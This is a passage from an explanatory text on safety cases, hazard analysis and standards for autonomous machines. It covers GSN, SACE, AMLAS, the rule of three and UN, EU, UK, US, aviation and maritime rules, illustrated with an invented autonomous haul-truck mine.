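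### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "trucks turn at 20 km/h or less". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and the context is where and when the claim applies. Many engineers draw these in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence.

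One requirement from the haul-truck analysis was that, before turning across a lane, a truck must slow until it can stop within the detector's reliable range. Here is a short case for it, with invented test results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | A truck turning across a lane can stop within the detector's reliable range |
| Context | Loaded trucks on released roads, day and night, wet or dry |
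| Argument | The main claim follows if claims 1 to 3 are true, because 21 metres is less than 30 |
| Claim 1 | Trucks turn at 20 km/h or less (evidence: speed logs from 2,000 turns) |
| Claim 2 | From 20 km/h, a truck stops within 21 metres on a wet road (evidence: brake tests) |
| Claim 3 | At 30 metres, the detector misses fewer than 1 vehicle in 1,000 (evidence: 3,000 encounters without a miss) |
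| Assumption | Water carts never leave a road too wet for a truck to decelerate at 1 metre per second squared |

STPA provides much of this. The main claim traces back to hazard H-1, and from there to a death. *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, uses the two techniques together. But the STPA tracing shows only why the mine needs the requirement. The safety case must also show that the trucks meet it, and that meeting it is enough.

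Writing down the assumption is useful in itself. It depends on how the cart drivers spray, which brake engineers can't control, so the mine has to make somebody responsible for checking it.

### SACE: the system in its surroundings

Researchers at the University of York have written two guides to building safety cases. One of them, SACE, covers the autonomous system as a whole. Its top-level claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, which the team supports by arguing separately for safety inside and outside the intended operating context. Each of SACE's eight stages ends with a template, called an argument pattern, that the team fills in.

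| Stage | Task | Example from the mine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does by itself, and where | List spraying water carts, not just "vehicles" |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examine each decision the system makes | A truck turns while a cart approaches |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Set requirements for the whole system | Lower the speed limit if a sensor fails |
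| 4. Safety requirements | Pass these down to the parts without losing their intent | Set a braking distance and a detection range |
| 5. Design | Justify the design choices | Check the detector against vehicle trackers |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers the design has introduced | Low sun dazzles a camera |
| 7. Operation out of context | Keep the system safe beyond its intended conditions | A ramp floods |
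| 8. Verification | Test, simulate or prove that it meets the requirements | Stage encounters at a junction |

Hawkins and colleagues name STPA, along with HAZOP and FRAM, as a method for finding what could go wrong outside the intended conditions at stage 7. For stage 6, they suggest HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees, and add guide words such as "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible" to suit machine perception.

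STPA probably has more to offer at stage 2, although SACE has its own procedure there. The analyst takes each decision and compares the real situation with the system's representation of it. For a truck about to turn across a lane, some of the combinations are:

| Cart approaching? | Detector reports a cart? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wait | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Turn | Possible collision |
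| Yes | No | Turn | Possible collision |
| No | Yes | Wait | Lost time, and an obstruction for traffic behind |

The hazardous scenario is then "the truck turns while a cart is approaching", regardless of the detector's output. Hawkins and colleagues leave out the system's belief because it is only a possible cause, and STPA keeps beliefs out of unsafe control actions for the same reason. A team could therefore copy most of the truck software's unsafe control actions into stage 2.

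The road-map editor's actions are harder to fit into SACE, which deals with the decisions of one autonomous system before it enters service. The editor, not the truck, decides to release an unsigned road. The case would probably include an assumption in stage 1 that every released junction has signs, and a team might never ask who makes sure of that. Hawkins and colleagues expect SACE to run alongside an existing safety process for the whole system. An STPA of the mine could be part of that process, and it would cover the editor's actions.

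Stage 7 also requires a close look at any plan to hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. A haul truck at 40 km/h travels almost 400 metres in that time, so relying on the operator to take over is a poor safeguard at a junction.

### AMLAS: the learned component

The second guide, AMLAS, covers machine-learning components such as the truck's detector. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out its six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, a 2022 safety case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake, adds that the verification data must not have influenced training in any way.

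Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must obey stop signs. They start from how many missed signs would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and work down to requirements for the detector:

- It must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.
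- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

In stage 2 they turn these into a target that machine-learning engineers can work with, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines misses, false alarms and position errors. The detector must reach it in rain, fog, glare and different light levels, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. The levels they list for these conditions make 1,728 combinations.

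A safety argument can easily go wrong in this translation. If testers pool the frames from all the signs, a detector that misses every sign in one frame out of 20 may score 95 per cent, and so may a detector that never recognises one sign in 20 because the paint has faded. The first does little harm, because the next frame usually corrects the mistake, but the second could kill somebody. The mine would therefore do better to count missed carts than missed frames. Paterson and colleagues ask for a justification that the final target satisfies the original requirements, and that justification has to cover problems like this one.

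STPA feeds into AMLAS at stage 1, which takes in the safety requirements for the whole system. The argument pattern for that stage includes the assumption that the system safety process identified those requirements correctly. If the STPA team overlooked a scenario, the detector's safety case could be internally sound and still miss a hazard in the mine. STPA can also help at stage 3, where a scenario about spraying carts becomes a requirement to record some of these carts. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes using AMLAS at the defence company Thales, together with STPA for malfunctions and SOTIF for unsuitable operating environments.

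McDermid and colleagues place two further analyses between SACE and AMLAS, one to find errors in the system's picture of the world and one to find decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. Thomas's scenario procedure similarly separates feedback from controller behaviour.

### UL 4600: is the case complete?

UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, is mainly a standard for judging whether a finished case has left anything out, whereas SACE and AMLAS are procedures for building a case. It contains long lists of topics, hazards and common mistakes that a case for an autonomous vehicle should address. Developers choose their own methods, and an independent assessor checks that the case deals with each applicable item or gives a good reason for excluding it. The standard also calls for performance indicators once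 the vehicle is in service, but it doesn't set an acceptable accident rate.

Such lists work well for reminding developers of problems that others have already run into, but less well for finding hazards peculiar to one site. A general prompt about changes to the road network might lead the mine's team to the unsigned junction, but only if somebody knew that the junction existed. A case can also address every item with poor evidence, so an assessor has to judge the quality of the evidence as well as the completeness of the case.

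### Leveson's objection

Leveson is the best-known critic of the whole approach. Her main objection, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. A hazard analyst does the opposite, starting from a loss and looking for ways it could happen.

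All three claims in the case for the turning truck could be true and the truck could still cause a collision. A cart approaching at 40 km/h covers 30 metres in under three seconds, but the truck needs about six and a half seconds to stop on a wet road, and it may come to rest in the cart's lane. The requirement was too weak because it covered the truck's stopping distance but not the cart's movement. Someone trying to prove the main claim wrong would be more likely to ask what the cart was doing than someone collecting evidence for the claim, who would test the brakes again.

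The standard example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

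Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, since offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation. Comparing accident rates in one industry before and after it adopted safety cases would be more informative, though other things would have changed too.

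Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all helped to write SACE, reject some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write them only at the end of a project. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Chris Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of it.

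Some practitioners disagree. A contributor to a mailing list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, and knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. The contributor also thought that rules could introduce their own biases, citing a weak provision in IEC 61508 for software already "proven in use". This is one person's experience, but a team filling in a compliance checklist can also look only for what it hopes to find.

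### Counter-evidence, reviewers and recorded doubts

Defenders of safety cases have proposed several remedies, one of which is to make doubts part of the case. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, authors record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and then either answer them or change the claim. A defeater for the turning truck would be "the truck may stop in the path of an approaching cart". If the truck takes six seconds to clear the lane, a cart at 40 km/h covers 67 metres in that time. The truck therefore has to wait unless the lane is clear for at least 67 metres, so evidence about the detector's performance at 30 metres is no longer enough.

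The case should also include unfavourable results. If the detector missed two carts in an earlier trial, a reader needs to know about the misses, what the engineers changed, and whether they then repeated the trial. SACE similarly requires a separate argument that the hazard analysis has produced an adequate list of hazardous scenarios.

Independent review is another remedy. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that design reviewers for high-risk systems may need to come from a different organisation. This helps only if the reviewers do their job properly. Haddon-Cave also criticised the Nimrod project's independent adviser. Reviewers who first read a well-written argument may also adopt its framing of the problem. The mine could first give them the junction plan and the main claim, ask how the claim might be false, and then show them the argument.

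These remedies all make the document longer. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which is based on Assurance 2.0, notes that people from different disciplines struggle to follow the logic of large cases or to assess the remaining risk. A doubt recorded deep in a long case may therefore not help anyone. The remedies are sensible, but there seems to be little experimental evidence on how much they reduce the bias, and a team can record easy doubts as readily as it can collect favourable evidence.

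### How safe is "sufficiently safe"?

Even a complete and honest case needs a standard to meet. SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input and does not cover how to choose one. To illustrate the difficulty of choosing, Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation in which no option won a majority. The options were that a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver.

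Averages can also hide who bears the risk. If autonomous trucks halved the mine's injuries overall but doubled those of water cart drivers, the average would show an improvement that the drivers could reasonably reject. Hawkins and colleagues mention the alternative of judging performance scenario by scenario, which would reveal the drivers' increased risk. They also point out that the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable, usually engineers, are often not the people exposed to it.

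### The rule of three

Suppose the mine's target is less than one fatal collision per 10 million truck hours (an invented figure). It might hope to show that it meets this target by running the trucks and counting collisions.

If fatal collisions happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in n hours is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when λ = ln(20)/n, or very nearly 3/n. So after n hours without a fatal collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For the forest drone's 20 successful flights, the rule gives an upper bound of 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14 per cent.

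To get the bound down to one in 10 million hours, the mine needs 30 million hours without a fatal collision. A fleet of 50 trucks, each running 6,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to reach that total. If one fatal collision happened, the mine would need about 47 million hours. Showing that wheel braking meets the aviation requirement of fewer than five total losses in ten million flights would take six million flights without one. The trucks may still be safe enough, since the true rate may be far below the bound, but a clean record of realistic length can't show that.

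The arithmetic is also optimistic, because it depends on several assumptions:

- **The test hours resemble the hours in service.** A million hours in the wet season, when the carts are parked, reveal almost nothing about spraying carts.
- **The rate is constant and the events are independent.** If one dusty week can cause several collisions, the hours in that week are not separate trials.
- **The system stays the same.** Retraining the detector creates a new system, and the old hours count towards it only if somebody can justify carrying them over.
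- **Nobody keeps trying until a version passes.** If 20 versions all have a true rate of exactly 3/n, the chance that at least one gets through n hours without a collision is 64 per cent.

Engineers can get further by testing the parts of an accident separately. Suppose a truck meets an approaching cart once every 10 hours. The detector shows no misses in 3,000 staged encounters, so its miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, and a separate check using trackers passes 3,000 tests of its own. If the two fail independently, both miss a cart at most 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 times per hour, which is once in 10 million hours. The mine has replaced 30 million hours of driving with 6,000 tests. (The combined confidence is a little lower, because both bounds have to hold.)

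As with the pallet truck's two scanners, this works only if the failures are independent, but an electrical fault could switch off both a cart's tracker and its lights. Hazard analysis is used to look for such shared causes, so the statistics still depend on someone identifying them.

### Should the remaining risk have a number?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place. Supporters of quantifying it argue that a number helps with practical decisions, such as whether a mine should spend money on a second sensor or on moving a road when both would improve safety. A number also gives critics something definite to challenge. Opponents of quantification such as Leveson and Thomas reply, as they do about fault trees, that flaws in software design are not random.

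Both sides have a point. Software does the same thing whenever it receives the same input in the same state, but the inputs vary, so a flawed program fails at some rate in a given pattern of use. For example, engineers could have estimated from leg tests how often the Mars Polar Lander's code would register a jolt as a touchdown, but only if they had known about the flaw, in which case they would have fixed it. For flaws that nobody has found, the only direct evidence is a long record of use, which usually proves little under the rule of three.

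Measuring reliability makes more sense for a learned detector than it did for the lander's code, because testers can measure how often the detector misses a cart without knowing why. Leaving that miss rate out of the safety case would discard some of its best evidence. But the rate doesn't show whether the requirement was right, as the example of the approaching cart showed. A sensible case would give measured miss rates and stopping distances, along with the conditions they were measured under. It would not multiply them by a guess at the probability of a missing requirement to produce one figure for the whole mine.

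Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the safety argument itself, an idea that NASA (2016) examined in a report on safety cases. One difficulty is that a simple calculation can give higher confidence to a less detailed argument. If a claim depends on ten smaller claims, each with 95 per cent confidence, and the doubts are independent, the overall confidence is about 60 per cent. If a team merged the ten into two vague claims and gave each of those 95 per cent, the overall confidence would be about 90 per cent.

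### Gaps in current cases

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of an international workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. Many current techniques still resemble those used for conventional machines. In one of the report's case studies, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robot arm designed to catch space debris, then tested them in simulation and on a physical rig. Hardware limits affected some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation, so a safety case based on simulation alone would have overstated how well the arm performed.

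At a workshop in 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed what they would want to see in a safety case for an autonomous inspection robot. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that these included explicit assumptions, physical as well as simulated tests, proof that operators can intervene, and evidence that the safety system is independent of the AI. Participants also said that established standards and benchmarks were lacking, which makes it hard for a developer to know how much of each is enough.

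The other large gap is the work system. SACE and AMLAS cover the machine and its learned parts in great detail, but give much less attention to the people who maintain, schedule and supervise it. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has since published the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), which, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, brings the technical and sociotechnical sides into one case. At the mine, the claim that the detector finds spraying carts would then appear beside the claim that nobody releases a road without signs. The second claim would also need evidence, and the sign crew's inspection records would be a good place to start.

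## What do standards and regulators require?

An autonomous haul truck could hit a water cart for at least four reasons. A brake valve might stick. Spray might hide the cart from the sensors, even though the sensors and brakes both work. The people who trained the detector might never have recorded a spraying cart. Or the road-map editor might have released a junction without signs. Standards committees have worked on the first kind of cause for decades and on the second and third only recently, and they have done least about the fourth.

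Most standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding. They also take years to write, and several of the most important ones for autonomous machines were still drafts in early December 2026.

### Failures of electronics and software

IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for programmable safety systems, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic equipment working correctly. A team lists the functions that keep people safe, such as an emergency stop, and gives each a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. These limits apply to random hardware failures. For design errors, the standard prescribes development techniques, which become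 stricter at higher levels.

The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of a third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, but the standard was still in development. The new text clarifies how AI, human factors and security fit in, but it sets requirements on them only for the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. It would give the mine's team a reason to consider the road-map editor when looking for hazards, but little help with redesigning the editor's screen.

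ISO 26262 adapts the same approach to cars. Engineers rate the severity of a possible harm from 1 to 3, how often the situation arises from 1 to 4, and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm from 1 to 3. The standard's table for combining these ratings is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A brake fault that could kill somebody in everyday traffic scores 10 if drivers can seldom avoid the crash, and 8 if nearly all of them can. A judgment about whether drivers can avoid a crash can therefore lower the requirement by two levels. That reduction isn't justified for a driverless car, because nobody aboard is driving and a remote operator who needs half a minute to take over would be too slow to avoid the crash.

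The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of its successor on 14 October 2026. According to that draft, *Road vehicles*, the standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, including interactions between electronic systems, but not how well the systems work when nothing malfunctions (their nominal performance). It also sets requirements for companies that develop parts of a vehicle separately, which is useful when one company's driving software runs in another's car. It does not cover how a fleet owner supervises the people who watch the road.

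Aircraft makers use a pair of SAE documents from December 2023. ARP4754B describes how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A describes how to assess their safety, with methods that include FMEA and fault trees. The more severe the effect of a failure, the more rigorous the development must be, and a failure that could destroy the aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators accept ARP4761 as a means of complying with their safety rules, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. In June 2026 SAE International added the *ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, which contains recommendations but no regulatory requirements. Assessors using these documents consider the crew, because the severity of a failure depends on what the pilots do next. Boeing's assumption about how the 737 MAX's pilots would respond to a failure was wrong.

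### SOTIF: dangerous without a failure

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers cases like the Tempe crash, in which the car's computers and sensors did not break down.

The standard's two main concepts are functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A functional insufficiency is a limitation in what engineers specified or in what the system can do, such as a detector whose range is shorter in spray. A triggering condition is something in the surroundings that turns the limitation into dangerous behaviour, such as a water cart spraying just beyond a bend. Analysts look for pairs of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and sort driving scenarios into four groups, shown here with examples from the mine.

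| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A parked cart in clear air | A new type of excavator that the detector would recognise |
| Hazardous | A cart spraying at night | Low sun on a wet road, before anyone has tried it |

Developers try to shrink both groups of hazardous scenarios, the known and the unknown. They address known scenarios by changing the design or restricting where the vehicle may drive, and then testing the result. They search for unknown ones by driving in varied conditions, running simulations and analysing the design. They can never show that the unknown group is empty, and the rule of three limits what they can infer about its size from a record without accidents.

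SOTIF also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a developer has to consider a driver who watches television while the car drives. It is less help in explaining why the driver's employer cut the crew to one person. STPA suits this kind of work, and MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* lists a forerunner of ISO 21448 among the standards that mention or use the method.

### Machine learning

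In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers learned functions in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 includes guidance on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems (ISO, 2024), and an earlier draft has a section on how this work connects with the safety activities for the whole system. As with the York guide AMLAS, the detector's developers rely on someone else to have identified the right vehicle-level hazards, and neither document would lead them to consider the sign crew.

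The main cross-industry document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI. It gives information but sets no requirements, though a planned successor, TS 22440-1, would set some. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's list of projects, describes three situations it will cover: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that keeps an AI system safe, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The filter around a neural network belongs to the second, and language models that draft safety requirements may belong to the third.

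Aviation has a harder problem because its certification depends on tracing software back to written requirements. Machine-learning functions come from data instead, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Regulators and manufacturers are therefore developing "learning assurance", which uses evidence about the data, training and tests to justify confidence in the trained model.

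The planned standard for this, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. The Air Current reports that the first version will apply only to models that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. That would cover a detector like the haul truck's but not the forest drone's reinforcement learning network. The working group plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027.

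It has also put human factors in a separate report, due at the end of 2026. The division makes the work manageable, but a manufacturer who reads only ED-324 could miss that a pilot's reaction to a model's mistakes can determine whether they are dangerous.

### What counts as an STPA

Two SAE documents cover STPA itself. J3187, a recommended practice, explains how to perform an STPA. SAE first wrote it for cars, and MIT's list includes a revision for any industry. J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*, states what an STPA must contain. SAE issued this 42-page standard on 25 March 2025.

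Mark Vernacchia, who chaired the task force, says in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that people from more than 47 companies worked on the standard over five years. He describes how it divides each of STPA's four steps into smaller ones, each with an objective, a set of activities and a list of documents that the team must produce. It also covers management support, who should take part, what facilitators do, and a plan for carrying out the analysis.

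If a mine's contract for its trucks required the supplier to follow J3307, the mine could demand the control structure, the unsafe control actions and the loss scenarios, and send the work back if any were missing. This would partly solve a problem for FAA staff, who said they lacked criteria for reviewing an STPA. But a team could produce all three and still leave the road-map editor out of the analysis. Because J3307 is a standard for the analysis rather than the truck, it also sets no level of acceptable risk.

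Companies do not have to use the standard unless a regulator or customer requires it. SAE International suggests it may help meet contractual or regulatory requirements, such as a defence contract that makes STPA mandatory. The standard also advises practitioners to keep up with improvements to the method, and Vernacchia gives Thomas's 2024 scenario procedure as an example. Two suppliers could therefore both conform while carrying out step 4 of STPA quite differently.

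### IEC 63187-1 and the whole organisation

A defence project often combines equipment from many suppliers, each with its own subcontractors and standards. *IEC 63187*, a paper on a planned standard for such projects, explains that existing standards tend to suit single organisations and to focus on failures of parts, whereas important dangers emerge from the system as a whole. It adds that the risk changes with where and how the armed forces use the equipment. *Extending Systems Engineering for Safety-Critical Defence Applications* (Potiron and Inge, 2024) presents the standard's first part, IEC 63187-1, as an extension of systems engineering.

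The draft, IEC's *Systems engineering* (2025), has an unusually wide scope for a safety standard. It covers leadership, purchasing, staffing, operation, maintenance and disposal, as well as the technical, departmental and organisational independence of those who check the work. It also has a section on hazard ownership, which is easy to apply to the mine even though the mine isn't a defence project. The hazard "a truck is too close to a crewed vehicle" involves a software supplier, the road-map editor and perhaps a contractor who drives the water cart. Each could assume the hazard is someone else's responsibility until one of them is required to own it.

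IEC has not published this standard. The vote on the draft closed on 28 November 2025, according to IEC's *Systems engineering*. The German version, DIN's *Systems engineering* (2026), dates from the end of July 2026 and is still a draft. IEC's European listing gives 4 April 2027 as the publication date. The wording could change before then, so a project that adopts the draft now may have to revise its plans.

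### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It has no force in a country until that country writes it into national law. China has based more detailed national rules on the draft of the UN rules.

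Regulation 185 will enter into force at about the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The formal notice to those countries (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to do so. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

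Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise what a manufacturer must have:

- an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation's own arrangements for finding and controlling risks, which extends to suppliers and service providers
- a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver
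- evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads
- a way to disable the driving system remotely.

The rules also assume that the software does not learn in the vehicle in ways that change how it drives. Japan's representative said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. This makes the quality of the hazard analysis more important, because a weak analysis can weaken the other evidence without causing the vehicle to fail any test.

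Remote staff are the most obvious gap in the draft regulation. According to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft refers to "remote" 19 times, but the only such term it defines is remote termination, which means disabling the driving system from a distance. A British paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, distinguishes four kinds of support: termination, monitoring a fleet, giving information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself, and driving a vehicle remotely.

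An STPA team would also separate remote advice from remote driving, because they can go wrong in different ways. Someone who tells a stopped car that the road ahead is clear may be unable to see a child behind a van, while a remote driver may see the child late because the video is delayed. The British paper also suggests considering what a vehicle must do when the support it expects does not arrive, a case that STPA lists under "not provided" in its table of unsafe control actions.

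Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have warned that the regulation could be read as requiring the system to start handing control back to a user in the car whenever the user asks, even if the user is not available to drive. Under that reading, the regulation would require an unsafe control action. They want the system to start a handover only if it can establish that the user is available, and to keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover is complete.

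The United Kingdom has found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. It has also considered separate approval for a driving system that a supplier sells to several carmakers. This could avoid repeated audits, but the supplier might withhold information and it might be unclear who is legally responsible. The conflict between Uber's software and Volvo's emergency braking shows why somebody has to examine the driving system and the vehicle together.

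Two proposals deal with learned functions. Japan wants to work out whether systems in which one AI model does the whole driving task need their own rules, because investigators may be unable to trace a crash to its cause inside such a system. The Netherlands proposes an AI management system covering data, training, testing and changes to the model. Audits would then cover the data team, much as an STPA does when it models the development process as a control structure.

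### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles on fixed routes, combines tests with oversight of the manufacturer. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and a documented safety concept, and the authorities assess both. The regulation recognises remote operators who can intervene without driving the vehicle. The manufacturer must give an operating manual to these operators and to the companies that run and maintain the vehicles. The regulation assigns the work fairly clearly, but it would take a study of the job to find out whether a tired operator can follow the manual.

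It also names STPA but does not require it. A manufacturer may base its safety analysis on FMEA, fault trees, STPA or a similar process. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping has much the same wording.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility more explicitly. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must also be responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. An entity or operator that withholds safety information from the regulator may be committing a crime.

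The Act aims for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, but leaves most of the detail to later regulations, including what evidence a company must submit and what the operator must do about maintenance. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help the UK prepare for automated vehicles.

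### The United States

No U.S. federal rule requires developers of automated vehicles to have a safety management system or a safety case, or to undergo an audit. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which must be objective and measurable. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a defect, but that usually happens after the vehicle is on the road. States set their own conditions for testing and operation.

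The federal government has considered going further, mostly by voluntary means. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program for companies in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). A year later, it sought comments on the draft UN rules, including whether they conflicted with American standards, in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the possible chapters include safety management, safety cases, remote assistance and fleet maintenance, and that the comment period runs until 31 July 2027. If NHTSA writes them all, the guidance will cover most of the people missing from the chain of events in the Tempe crash.

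In its comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the American car industry, supported adopting the UN rules but objected to regulating how companies work internally. It wrote, "Process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor," and argued that third-party review does not make the judgements in the process any less subjective. It wanted rules that state objectives and let manufacturers choose how to meet them.

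The objection is partly valid, since an auditor can approve an excellent procedure that produces a poor control structure. But the Alliance also complained that nobody can yet measure the standard of a "competent and careful human driver". If regulators can't yet measure the outcome well, they have more reason to examine the process. Otherwise they must wait for enough driving to measure the outcome, and by then people will have been injured.

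### Aircraft

Aviation law already covers organisations as well as aircraft. Airlines, manufacturers and maintenance organisations need approval, and in Europe they must have safety management systems that the authorities audit. Regulators have not yet settled what evidence to require for AI. In November 2025 the European regulator, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. These are still only a proposal, and EASA hopes to extend the framework to other areas of aviation later.

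EASA (2026) accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, how alerts and overrides work, and who is responsible for a decision when automation is advanced. It also says the effort should match the risk. For example, a tool may need no approval of its own if somebody actually checks everything it produces independently.

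These questions resemble those in an STPA. EASA does not tell applicants how to answer them, so one company might model the crew as controllers while another might only attach its training syllabus.

### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Under the timetable it agreed in 2025, it would adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in January 2032. For now, shipowners therefore depend on existing law and on the country where their ship is registered.

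That law includes the International Safety Management Code, which grew partly out of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. The code requires every shipping company to have a safety management system, maintenance procedures, and a named person ashore with direct access to top management. Authorities audit the company and its ships. The code does not require a safety case for each ship, but it was written to address the kind of pressures shown in Rasmussen's diagram of the disaster.

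IMO's drafts for autonomous ships keep a human master responsible for every ship, though the master may be ashore, and bring the remote operations centre into the company's safety management system. This would cover much of what could go wrong in Zhang and colleagues' example of a late command, including the operator's training and workload. A company could still meet the rules without working out how those factors combine.

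The main rules compare as follows.

| Rules | Safety management system | Safety case | Audit | Remote staff and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The manufacturer's system extends to service providers, but most remote roles have no definition |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | A safety concept with evidence | Yes | The manufacturer writes the manual and operators follow it |
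| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | A licensed operator handles problems during journeys with nobody in charge on board |
| US federal rules for vehicles | No | No | No | Companies, under state law |
| EU aviation rules | Yes | A safety assessment | Yes | Approved operators and maintenance organisations |
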